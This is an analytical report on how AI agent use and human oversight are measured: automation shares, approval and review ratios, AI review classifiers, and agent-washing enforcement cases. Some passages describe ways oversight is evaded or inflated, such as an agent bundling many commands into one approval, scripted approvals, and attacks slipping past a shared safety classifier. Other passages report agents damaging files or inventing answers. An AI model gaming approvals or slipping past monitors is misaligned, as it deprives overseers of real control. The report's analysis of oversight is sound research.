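Augmentation made up 57% of conversations and automation 43%. Handa and colleagues couldn't see what people did with the answers. For example, someone who asks for a finished email and then rewrites half of it has collaborated more than the "directive" label suggests.

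Automation and augmentation are also hard to tell apart. A feedback loop counts as automation even if a person pastes in every error message by hand. In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) illustrates a feedback loop with a request to edit an email and then make it more casual. That is very similar to drafting a marketing strategy and then adding metrics, which counts as augmentation.

People reviewed 150 conversations to check the labels and agreed that Claude had chosen the best pattern in 90.7% of them. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be from about 86% to 95%. Some mistakes, such as confusing learning with validation, wouldn't affect the automation share.

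### The chat series

The table shows the split on Claude.ai. The remaining conversations, about 3 or 4%, fit none of the five patterns. This probably explains why Anthropic (2026) later gave the first split as 41% and 56%.

| Sample | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% |

The February figures come from secondary reports. PPC Land gives the augmentation share, and Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) gives both figures.

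August 2025 is the only sample in which automation exceeded augmentation, and that result depends on which model labelled the conversations. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. When they relabelled the same conversations with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%, so automation would probably have stayed below augmentation. The rise in directive use is more credible than automation's lead, because it was still significant with the older model and appeared across many occupations.

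The fall from August to November could also come from a change in the model that labels the conversations. Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the November sample, and the automation share fell by four points, the same as the difference between the two models' labels for August. Anthropic describes such effects as modest and suggests that new features, such as persistent memory, may have encouraged collaboration, but a modest effect would be enough to explain the change. Directive use fell from 39% to 32%, so feedback loops must have grown by about three points.

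The mix of people using Claude.ai also changed. Between November and February, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic (2026) links this partly to winter breaks and partly to an influx of casual users. The automation share could therefore change without any individual changing how much they delegate.

In June 2026 Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling and combined chat with Cowork, its product for longer agentic tasks. The main text of that edition gives no overall automation share. Such a figure wouldn't be comparable with the earlier ones anyway, because any change could be due to the addition of Cowork.

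### The API series

Automation is much more common on Anthropic's API. Appel and colleagues found that it made up 77% of API use in August 2025. In November the share was still about three-quarters, and 64% of API use was directive.

Part of the gap between the API and chat may come from the unit of measurement. On Claude.ai, the labelling model reads a whole conversation. On the API, it reads one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. A single exchange can't show much back-and-forth, so some collaborative sessions may be labelled directive.

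According to Anthropic, automation on its API "decreased sharply" in February 2026. By then Claude Code, a coding agent, made up a large share of the sampled API traffic. It splits a coding job into smaller calls, which Anthropic labels as separate tasks. PPC Land attributes the fall in automation to a change in how workflows are classified. That is plausible, though Anthropic mentions the splitting only to explain how tasks are distributed. Whatever the cause, the automation share fell while an agent's share of the traffic grew, which is a serious problem for anyone using the automation share to track agents.

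Anthropic also reports that coding has been moving from Claude.ai to the API. This alone could lower the automation share on both. Suppose people use Claude.ai for 100 tasks, 45 of them automated, and the API for another 100, 77 of them automated. Developers then move 20 coding tasks, 12 of them automated, from Claude.ai to the API. The automation share falls from 45% to 41% on Claude.ai (33 of 80 tasks) and from 77% to 74% on the API (89 of 120), even though people still automate 122 of the same 200 tasks.

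### Figures from other companies

OpenAI's published data on Codex don't divide use in the same way. OpenAI's count of human interventions in its own research tasks comes closer, but its researchers probably supervise agents differently from most customers.

OpenRouter classifies traffic as agentic, mixed or human by the timing and structure of requests, while Anthropic classifies requests by their content. OpenRouter might count both a program that sends thousands of documents for translation and a developer who goes back and forth with a coding agent all afternoon as agentic. Anthropic's data might count the first as directive and the second as task iteration. The 76% agentic share on OpenRouter in October 2026 is therefore not an update of the 77% automation share on Anthropic's API.

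Anthropic and Microsoft both found that schoolwork makes up a larger share of AI use in poorer countries, and leisure a larger share in richer ones. This agreement gives some outside support to Anthropic's data on what people use AI for, but it doesn't test the automation labels.

### Harmless automation and dangerous augmentation

Anthropic distinguishes automation from autonomy. Its example is a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves Claude few decisions to make. If the user only wants to read the paragraph, little can go wrong.

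If a criminal guided an agent through a break-in to a company's network, reviewing each result and suggesting what to try next, this would probably count as task iteration, a form of augmentation. Asking how to make a weapon would count as learning, which is also augmentation. More misuse of either kind would lower the automation share.

Anthropic also has Claude rate how much freedom users give it to make decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings don't always move with the automation share. In November 2025, a much larger share of use was automated on the API than on Claude.ai, but Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average. Between November and February, autonomy on Claude.ai rose while the automation share fell by one percentage point.

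The June edition found that autonomy varies by product. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Claude Code had higher autonomy ratings for 26 of 31 types of output, and the average gap across all conversations was 0.37 points. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used a Sonnet model, the gap was still 0.26 points. People may therefore delegate more when they switch products, even if the model stays the same.

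### A smaller share of a larger total

The automation share, like agents' share of web traffic, can fall while the number of automated tasks grows. Suppose people hold a million conversations with a model each month, half of them automated. A year later they hold five million a month, two million of them automated. The share has fallen from 50% to 40%, but the number of automated conversations has quadrupled.

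When the automated share of conversations falls from *s*₁ to *s*₂, the number of automated conversations still rises if total use grows by a factor of more than *s*₁/*s*₂. On Claude.ai, the share fell from 49% to 45% between August and November 2025, so the number rose if total use grew by more than about 9%. The index can't show whether it did, because Anthropic sampled a million conversations each time, regardless of the total.

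The share of AI use that is automation doesn't measure how much time people have for each hour of AI work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents in interactive use at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Employees therefore had only about ten minutes for each hour of agent work, but much of that work could still count as augmentation if they kept giving feedback.

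### What the breakdowns add

The best argument for tracking automation is that it reflects people's willingness to delegate, which capability evaluations and lists of an agent's tools can't measure. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. Users with a higher automation share thought AI could do more of their work without help. They may have learned what Claude can do by handing over tasks, or they may have delegated more because they already trusted it. In both cases, the automation labels seem to reflect how people approach the model.

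People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to use it in a directive way, that is, to delegate tasks to it. Anthropic had previously suggested that automation might be typical of more sophisticated users, and now treats this finding as evidence against that idea. An influx of beginners could therefore raise the automation share, which could then fall as they gained experience.

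Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with low Claude use per person were more likely to delegate complete tasks, even after adjusting for the kinds of tasks they did. A regulator in one of those countries who relies on the global average might therefore underestimate local delegation. But the data cover only Claude users, who may be unusual in a country where few people use it.

Breakdowns by task could be more useful as a warning. Between November 2025 and February 2026, automated trading and market operations at least doubled as a share of API use, as did sales and outreach. The trading category includes monitoring markets and proposing investments. The index doesn't show whether agents also place orders, but the growth could give a financial regulator reason to ask trading firms.

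Small differences matter more at the level of individual tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a paper on the economics of automation, labels each task as automation or augmentation, depending on which has the larger share. One task counts as augmentation because the split was 48.23% to 47.87%. Another, conferring with clients, also counts as augmentation, but 54.55% of its conversations were filtered out, so the label is based only on the rest. Switching to a different labelling model could easily reverse the first label, so a list of "automated" occupations built this way could change even if people worked exactly as before.

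### Relying on one company's figures

The automation share is a reasonably valid measure of how people phrase and follow up their requests, but a poor measure of live agent risk because it doesn't record what the model could access or what happened afterwards. Many of the conversations behind it don't involve an agent. Combining the automation labels with the risk scores that Anthropic gives tool calls would help, since an automated payment matters more for risk than an automated translation.

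Once Anthropic releases the data, anyone can download the breakdowns by task and country. Anthropic has also run a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude use. But outsiders can't relabel the original conversations, and Anthropic decides when to publish. The November 2025 results took about two months to appear, and the February 2026 results took about six weeks. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's public page for the index still listed 26 June as its last update.

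An outsider would struggle to manipulate the share, because raising it from 45% to 46% would take enough fake automated conversations to increase Claude.ai's total use by nearly 2%. Anthropic could change it much more easily by using a different labelling model or combining different products. It could also have Claude ask "Formal or informal?" before every translation, which might turn many directive conversations into task iteration without giving users meaningful control.

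Anthropic could make the series more trustworthy by having each new labelling model relabel the previous sample, so that readers could separate a change in behaviour from a change in the labels. Appel and colleagues did the reverse when they ran an older model on new data. If Anthropic also published the total number of conversations alongside the share, readers could see whether the number of automated conversations was growing.

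## Human review per agent action

Someone who hands an agent a whole task may still check every step, and someone who works closely with an agent may approve its actions without reading them. The automation share doesn't record the difference. Three ratios come closer:

- the approval share, which is the share of an agent's actions that a person approves before they run
- the inspection share, which is the share of actions that a person looks at afterwards
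- review time per action, which is the time people spend reviewing divided by the number of actions

### Half a second or 50 seconds

Suppose an agent takes 600 actions in an hour and its user spends five minutes of that hour reviewing them. That leaves half a second per action, which is too short to read most commands. But if only six of the actions (1%) are irreversible, close to the 0.8% that Anthropic found on its API, the user could review just those six for 50 seconds each. Giving all 600 actions 50 seconds each would take more than eight hours of review for every hour the agent runs. Average review time per action is half a second whether the user spreads the five minutes over all 600 actions or spends it on the six irreversible ones, but the user is far more likely to stop an irreversible mistake in the second case.

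The ratios therefore need weighting by consequence. If each action has a weight that reflects how much harm it could do, the weighted share is:

total weight of the reviewed actions / total weight of all actions

Suppose an irreversible action has a weight of 100 and any other action has a weight of 1. The 600 actions then weigh 1,194 in total. Reviewing only the six irreversible actions covers 1% of actions but 50% of the weight, while reviewing 300 of the reversible ones covers half of the actions but only 25% of the weight. The choice of 100 is arbitrary, so it may be simpler to report each ratio separately for irreversible actions.

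Reviewing an agent's edit to a file afterwards works well if someone can restore the old version, but later review can't undo a sent email. For irreversible actions, the approval share is the more useful of the two.

Weighting only works if someone can tell in advance which actions are dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Steps that are harmless individually can also combine to cause harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 960 approval decisions using four versions of an approval screen, one of which linked each request to the agent's earlier actions and their combined effect.

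### What Claude Code users approve

The best data on approvals come from Claude Code, which originally required users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic found in its February 2026 study that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Interruptions also became more common with experience. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%.

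On the API, humans appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, as is the overall figure of 73%. Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a tool call as having no human involvement, so at least about a quarter of tool calls probably had none that was visible. Customers may still have reviewed some of those actions later, outside the data Anthropic can see.

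### Do experienced users monitor instead?

Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee Claude but do it differently. New users check each action at the approval prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. Step-by-step approval also becomes less practical as tasks get longer, which would explain the lower human involvement in complex tasks.

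The argument is plausible, but the rates don't show that the same sessions had both auto-approval and monitoring. If experienced users fully auto-approve 40% of their sessions, most of their interruptions could still come from the other 60%. Anthropic would need to publish the interruption rate for auto-approved sessions alone.

The rates also count interruptions per turn, not per action. Suppose a new user's turns average ten actions and an experienced user's average 30. If the new user interrupts 5% of turns, that is one interruption per 200 actions, while an experienced user who interrupts 9% does so once per 333. The experienced user would then interrupt a larger share of turns but intervene less often per action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much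 more often.

Many interruptions have little to do with safety. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 of them. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%, and because they had already received enough help in 7%. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how closely users supervise the agent.

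Anthropic's argument is most convincing for software, where people can test the result before releasing it. In medicine or law, checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it, and Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring may develop more slowly there.

### Approving out of habit

Approvals are weak evidence of oversight if people give them automatically. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if 97% were safe.

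The same article describes an experiment that provides better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so answering more prompts seems to have made testers less careful.

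The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own code might do better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and showed less automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Anthropic also used the test results to promote a product that replaces the prompts. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

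Other evidence points to habit too. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line.

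People seem to pay more attention when the decision is larger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections are presumably about taste, but they suggest that people read the plans.

Standing permissions make the approval share harder to define. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. A rule that allows any Python command in practice allows almost anything. If one such rule covers 10,000 later actions, the approval share could be nearly 100% or nearly zero, depending on whether those actions count as approved. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests a more careful kind of standing permission, in which people write plain-language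 rules based on an action's consequences. Actions under rules like these probably deserve a separate category.

### Twice the output, half the careful review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on inspection after the work is done. The researchers studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and it becomes part of the project when merged.

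The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. AI use wasn't randomly assigned, and the heaviest users were already more productive, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

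Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The gain linked to AI use was a factor of 1.46 in the more cautious estimate by He and colleagues. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

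| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people did more substantive reviewing in total. But the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to 99, because volume grew while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

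The drop in review didn't visibly harm quality. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly. Much of the old review may have been unnecessary, or the damage may take longer to appear, since someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it. He et al. had no data on outages or security incidents, and concluded only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

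Pull requests are also a poor proxy for agent actions. An agent may make dozens of tool calls to produce one pull request, and the reviewer sees only the resulting code. If the agent deleted a test database along the way, a careful reviewer could approve the code without finding out.

### Reviews on GitHub

Outsiders can measure review in public software projects without a company's help. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in fairly popular GitHub projects. About 61% received no review, and AI alone reviewed 59% of the rest. People therefore helped review only about 16% of all the pull requests.

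That figure seems to reflect the projects more than whether AI wrote the code. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. However, about 26% of human comments on AI-written code were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with 2% on human-written code. The remaining comments include remarks such as "thanks", so even they aren't all evidence that somebody assessed the code.

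Bodkin and colleagues found a clearer decline in the depth of review in open-source AI projects. Their data cover 224 organisations and use the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, as the baseline. Among ordinary pull requests with no sign of AI use, the share that received a human review stayed near 80%. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of the baseline for pull requests with detected AI use and 46% for the others.

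Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. If reviewers had written the same number of comments, comments per line would have fallen to about 35% of the baseline. Reviewers may therefore have put in as much effort as before, spread over nearly three times as much code.

Human review was rarest for accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 merged pull requests in a quarter. Their review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, though it was around 40% in a fixed set of active projects that Bodkin and colleagues followed. The researchers identified these accounts by volume, regardless of AI use, so the decline doesn't measure agents specifically.

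Other studies give some evidence against the idea that people approve AI-written code with little review. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than human ones, even though agents' work was merged faster. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. He et al., who adjusted for the author, month and size of the change, found no difference in rounds. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less, but the survey didn't measure how they review them.

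The risk may depend more on who submits the work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects approved code written with AI faster and with less scrutiny when it came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when it came from core members. Those contributors are presumably less likely to notice that an agent has broken something elsewhere in the project.

### When the reviewer is an AI

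Human review is a less reliable measure of oversight when AI also reviews agents' actions. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three calls in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

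This change could sharply reduce the human approval share without reducing protection. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, compared with 13.6% for the human testers. The testers had rejected only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so having an inattentive person review what the AI had already passed would have added very little protection.

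Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because people chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic also benefits commercially from longer uninterrupted runs, and it reports in the same article that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests.

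When one AI classifier checks agents' actions for many customers, anyone who finds an attack it misses can use that attack against all of them. In tests with synthetic attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, one such classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Human reviewers miss more, but they don't all miss the same attacks.

AI review also doesn't necessarily free people to review code more carefully. Among developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but the results don't suggest that this removed the difficulty of handling so many pull requests. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that bots submitted more and larger pull requests after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer.

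The ratios should therefore separately count reviews by people alone, by AI alone and by both. A combined total would hide the shift at He and colleagues' company, where AI review expanded as human review shrank. Counting only human reviews would make it look as if oversight collapsed under auto mode.

Some users already supervise agents more closely when the work is more consequential. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes running three or four sessions at once in auto mode and checking in when needed. When Claude reviews other people's code on his behalf, he switches back to checking each review himself. The share of agent actions he approves would be very low, even though he checks the work that affects others.

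### Clicks and attention

Software can easily record who approved or rejected an action and when, but it records only indirect signs of whether the reviewer paid attention. If someone approves a long command after half a second, they almost certainly didn't read it, but a two-minute delay could mean that they read it carefully or that they were away from their desk.

Existing measures of review time have this problem. Jellyfish Research estimates supervision as the percentage of a turn during which a person is active. By this measure, in 83% of the longest turns people were active for at most 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. The measure seems to depend largely on typing, so it would miss someone who watches the screen without typing. The percentage also falls as turns get longer, even if the person types for the same amount of time. Two minutes of typing is half of a four-minute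 turn but about 2% of a 94-minute one.

In a study by He and colleagues, the time from the first human review to the merge was about 20% longer for AI-written pull requests. Most of that time is probably waiting, so the difference doesn't show that reviewers spent 20% longer reading.

Planted tests measure reviewers' attention more directly. A company could occasionally replace a real approval prompt with one for a dangerous action, make sure that approving it does nothing, and record how many reviewers object. The catch rate would show whether human review could have stopped a dangerous action. For example, it would reveal the problem in a system with a 100% approval share but a 5% catch rate.

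Bodkin and colleagues propose a slower test for AI laboratories, called a comprehension audit. Independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. If those people can't, development of that work stops until they can. This would measure understanding better than comment counts, which Bodkin and colleagues note can stay stable while understanding declines. But each audit requires preparation and a meeting, so audits can cover only a small sample.

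### Judging the three ratios

The approval share is a poor measure of oversight when it covers all actions, because most approvals are for harmless steps and many are automatic. It is a better measure when limited to irreversible actions and reported with a catch rate. The inspection share is useful for work that someone can still undo, such as code before its release. Review time per action is informative mainly when it is too short for careful review, such as half a second, because even a minute doesn't guarantee that the review was careful.

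Which ratio is relevant also depends on the type of harm. The approval rate for irreversible actions is directly relevant to accidents such as a deleted database. None of the ratios indicates the risk of deliberate misuse, because a criminal who reviews every action of their own agent would score perfectly. For correlated failure, the most relevant figure is probably the share of actions reviewed by a single company's AI and not by a person.

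Anyone can study code review on GitHub, and Duma et al. used a public dataset, but approval records belong to the companies that make or use the agents. Anthropic has published two sets of figures for Claude Code, but they measure different things, so they don't show a trend. He et al. can't share their company's data. For agents that handle payments or medical records, there seem to be no comparable published figures.

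All three ratios are easy to inflate. A script can click "approve" after a realistic delay, an employee can open every log without reading it, and an idle review window can add hours to the total. An agent can also put 100 commands into one script and ask for a single approval, which gives an approval share of 100% with one click. Attention to planted tests is harder to fake if an outsider chooses the tests. A company that chose its own could use commands so obviously dangerous that nobody would miss them.

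A regulator would learn most from how many irreversible actions agents take each month without human approval, how many of those an AI reviewer checked, and what share of bad actions human and AI reviewers each catch. Companies that run agents could already count many of these actions from their logs, but they would need to agree on which actions are irreversible.

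## Agent-washing and the distortion of self-reported figures

Most detailed figures on agents come from companies that make, sell or use them, and those companies decide what to call an agent. Agent-washing means selling ordinary chatbots, scripts or workflow software as agents. Suppose a clinic buys an "AI scheduling agent" that texts every patient the same reminder and cancels the appointment of anyone who replies "2". A programmer fixed every step in advance, and the product may not contain a language model. The clinic could still report in good faith on a survey that it uses an agent, and the seller could include the sale in its count of agents deployed.

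### Gartner's 130 vendors

In a June 2025 press release, the research firm Gartner defined agent-washing as rebranding existing products "without substantial agentic capabilities" (Gartner, 2025). Its examples were AI assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation, which is software that repeats fixed clicks and keystrokes. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the "thousands" of companies claiming to sell agents actually did. If there were 2,000 to 5,000 such companies, that would be 2.6% to 6.5% of them.

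The press release doesn't explain how Gartner arrived at 130. It refers clients to a report on avoiding failure with agents, which The Stack names as the source of the number. Without the criteria, outsiders can't tell whether Gartner would count a chatbot with one booking tool as an agent, though it would be one under Anthropic's definition. Gartner also sells advice to companies choosing software, so it benefits if they believe the choice is difficult.

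The estimate counts sellers regardless of size. If the 130 include the largest sellers, most of the agents in use could be genuine even though most sellers don't sell genuine ones. Agent-washing also affects some indicators much more than others. A relabelled script inflates sales figures and survey results, but it doesn't add to token counts because it never calls a language model.

Gartner repeated the warning in May 2026, this time about supply chain planning software, but gave no new count. According to IT-Online's *Supply chain planning threatened by AI hype and 'agent washing'* (2026), Gartner analyst Jan Snoeckx said that most "agentic" features in that field interpret questions and make recommendations, but don't change how companies reach decisions. The figure of 130 dates from mid-2025 and probably shouldn't serve as a current estimate, because a seller whose product failed Gartner's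 test then may since have connected it to a much more capable model.

### Deals, agents and tasks

A company that sells genuine agents can still report its figures in a flattering unit. The table shows four numbers that a hypothetical software company could announce for the same month.

| What the company counts | Number | What could raise it without agents doing more |
|---|---|---|
| Deals signed | 2,000 | Adding agents to contracts that customers were renewing anyway |
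| Agents created | 50,000 | Giving every employee of a customer a ready-made agent |
| Agents active that month | 4,000 | Counting an agent as active whenever someone opens it |
| Tasks completed | 300,000 | Splitting one job into several tasks |

The company could announce 50,000 agents even though 92% of them did nothing that month. It could also switch units from one year to the next and present the resulting increase as growth.

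The number of agents created could soon become the least informative of the four. InfoCom's *Η Gartner βλέπει εκρηκτική αύξηση των AI agents στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026) reports a Gartner forecast that large companies will go from about 15 agents each in 2025 to as many as 150,000 by 2028. If every Fortune 500 company reached 150,000, they would have 75 million agents in total. Gartner still expects people to stay involved in the agents' work, so the forecast doesn't imply a 10,000-fold increase in what agents do alone.

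Counts of completed tasks reflect what agents do more closely. Visa counted this way when it announced "hundreds" of purchases started by agents, which may be why its number was so modest.

### Presto's 95%

Even a count of completed tasks can mislead if the company chooses which people's help to leave out. Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. It told investors that the system had "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer, and "non-intervention" rates above 95%.

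The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, found in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) that Presto's reported rates measured the share of orders completed without help from restaurant staff. The rates did not account for help from workers in the Philippines, India and elsewhere whom Presto had hired to process orders.

The first version of Presto's own technology, which it began to install in September 2022, turned the customer's speech into text, and a worker abroad read the text and entered every order. Presto could therefore report that more than 95% of orders involved no restaurant staff, even though workers abroad had entered all of them. In a later version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, workers entered about 70% of orders, so the software handled roughly 30% alone.

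Another company's technology produced the figures for Presto's largest customer. That company also supplied the data, which Presto didn't verify independently. Some of Presto's executives saw that the terms were misleading, and in January 2023 one of them objected that Presto was not disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

The first version of Presto's own technology wasn't an agent, because it only transcribed speech for people to act on. An investor who read only the reported rate would have concluded that it was among the most autonomous commercial systems of its time.

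### What surveys count as adoption

Some of these labels probably end up in survey results, because a manager who responds may call a product an agent if the seller does. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. At companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% of respondents said their company was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies, the share stayed at about 22%.

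McKinsey's definition of an agent is fairly strict. The system must act in the real world and be able to plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself. But respondents decided whether their own products met it. Of the respondents who use AI in their jobs, 72% were executives or senior managers, who may know what the company bought but not how often someone has to step in.

The rise from 27% to 40% is probably too large to be chance. The 2026 figure comes from 595 respondents at large companies, which gives a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. It is harder to tell how much agent use the 40% represents, because a company counts even if it is scaling agents in only one business function, such as IT or marketing.

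Across companies of all sizes, no more than 12% of respondents were scaling agents in any one function. The shares for the 11 functions add up to 84%, and roughly 29% of respondents reported scaling agents in at least one, so the average company in that group was scaling them in about three. Coding may explain much of the figure for large companies, because 31% of them were scaling software coding agents.

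Other surveys use different thresholds for adoption. In Gartner (2025), 81% of marketing technology leaders said they were piloting agents or had already introduced them. In an undated release that discusses spending in 2025, Gartner reported that only 22% of organisations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach.

| Survey | Who answered | What counts | Share |
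|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, October 2025 | Marketing technology leaders | Piloting or using agents | 81% |
| McKinsey, 2026 | Large companies | Any use of agents, including experiments | 73% |
| McKinsey, 2026 | Large companies | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
| Gartner, undated | Organisations | Successfully scaling AI of any kind across several business units, or an "AI-first" approach | 22% |
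| McKinsey, 2026 | Companies of all sizes | Scaling agents in the most common function | 12% |

Gartner's 22% covers all AI, so the figure for agents alone should be lower under the same test. In McKinsey's nearest equivalent, 44% of respondents said AI was scaling across their company. Gartner's stricter wording may explain much of the gap, though the two surveys also questioned different people. If that wording also halved the figure for agents, about 20% of large companies would meet Gartner's test, but this is a guess.

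Customer disappointment is weak evidence of agent-washing. In Gartner's marketing survey, 45% of leaders with agents in pilots or in production said vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. Some of these leaders may have bought relabelled chatbots, but a genuine agent can also fail to increase sales.

None of these surveys measures how much agents can do without a person. It would be more useful to ask the staff who run the systems how many times in the past month an agent had moved money or deleted a record without a person's approval.

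### Enforcement against false claims

US regulators have pursued false claims about AI under existing laws against fraud and deceptive advertising. The earliest SEC cases didn't concern agents. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over statements about how they used AI, according to Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026).

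Several later cases involved software that would supposedly act by itself. *Was the AI in the Code, or Just in the Valuation?* (Nisli, 2026) describes the cases over Nate and PGI Global, and *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (Legal 500, 2026) covers the one over TSAI Pro.

| Company | What it claimed | What the authorities alleged or found | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
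| Presto | Its system removed the need for people to take orders | Workers abroad processed most orders | SEC order to stop, with no payment |
| Nate | Its app completed 93% to 97% of purchases automatically | Contract workers handled most orders | Civil and criminal charges against the founder in April 2025 |
| Air AI | Its "AI agents" could replace sales staff | The software often couldn't make calls or book appointments | Settlement with a sales ban and $50,000 to pay |
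| PGI Global | Its AI platform traded automatically | The platform didn't exist | 20-year prison sentence for the founder |
| TSAI Pro | Customers could rent AI trading bots | The bots didn't exist | SEC complaint of September 2026, pending |

The case most directly about agents was the one the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought against Air AI. DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) suggests it may be the first consumer protection case over the marketing of agentic AI. Air AI said its product could hold phone calls of 10 to 40 minutes and "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications".

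The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that some buyers never received the product, and that those who did had to write an answer in advance for every question a caller might ask. One buyer spent months creating a test agent for a construction company. The agent read out parts of its script that callers weren't supposed to hear, hung up on people, and invented answers when he hadn't supplied any.

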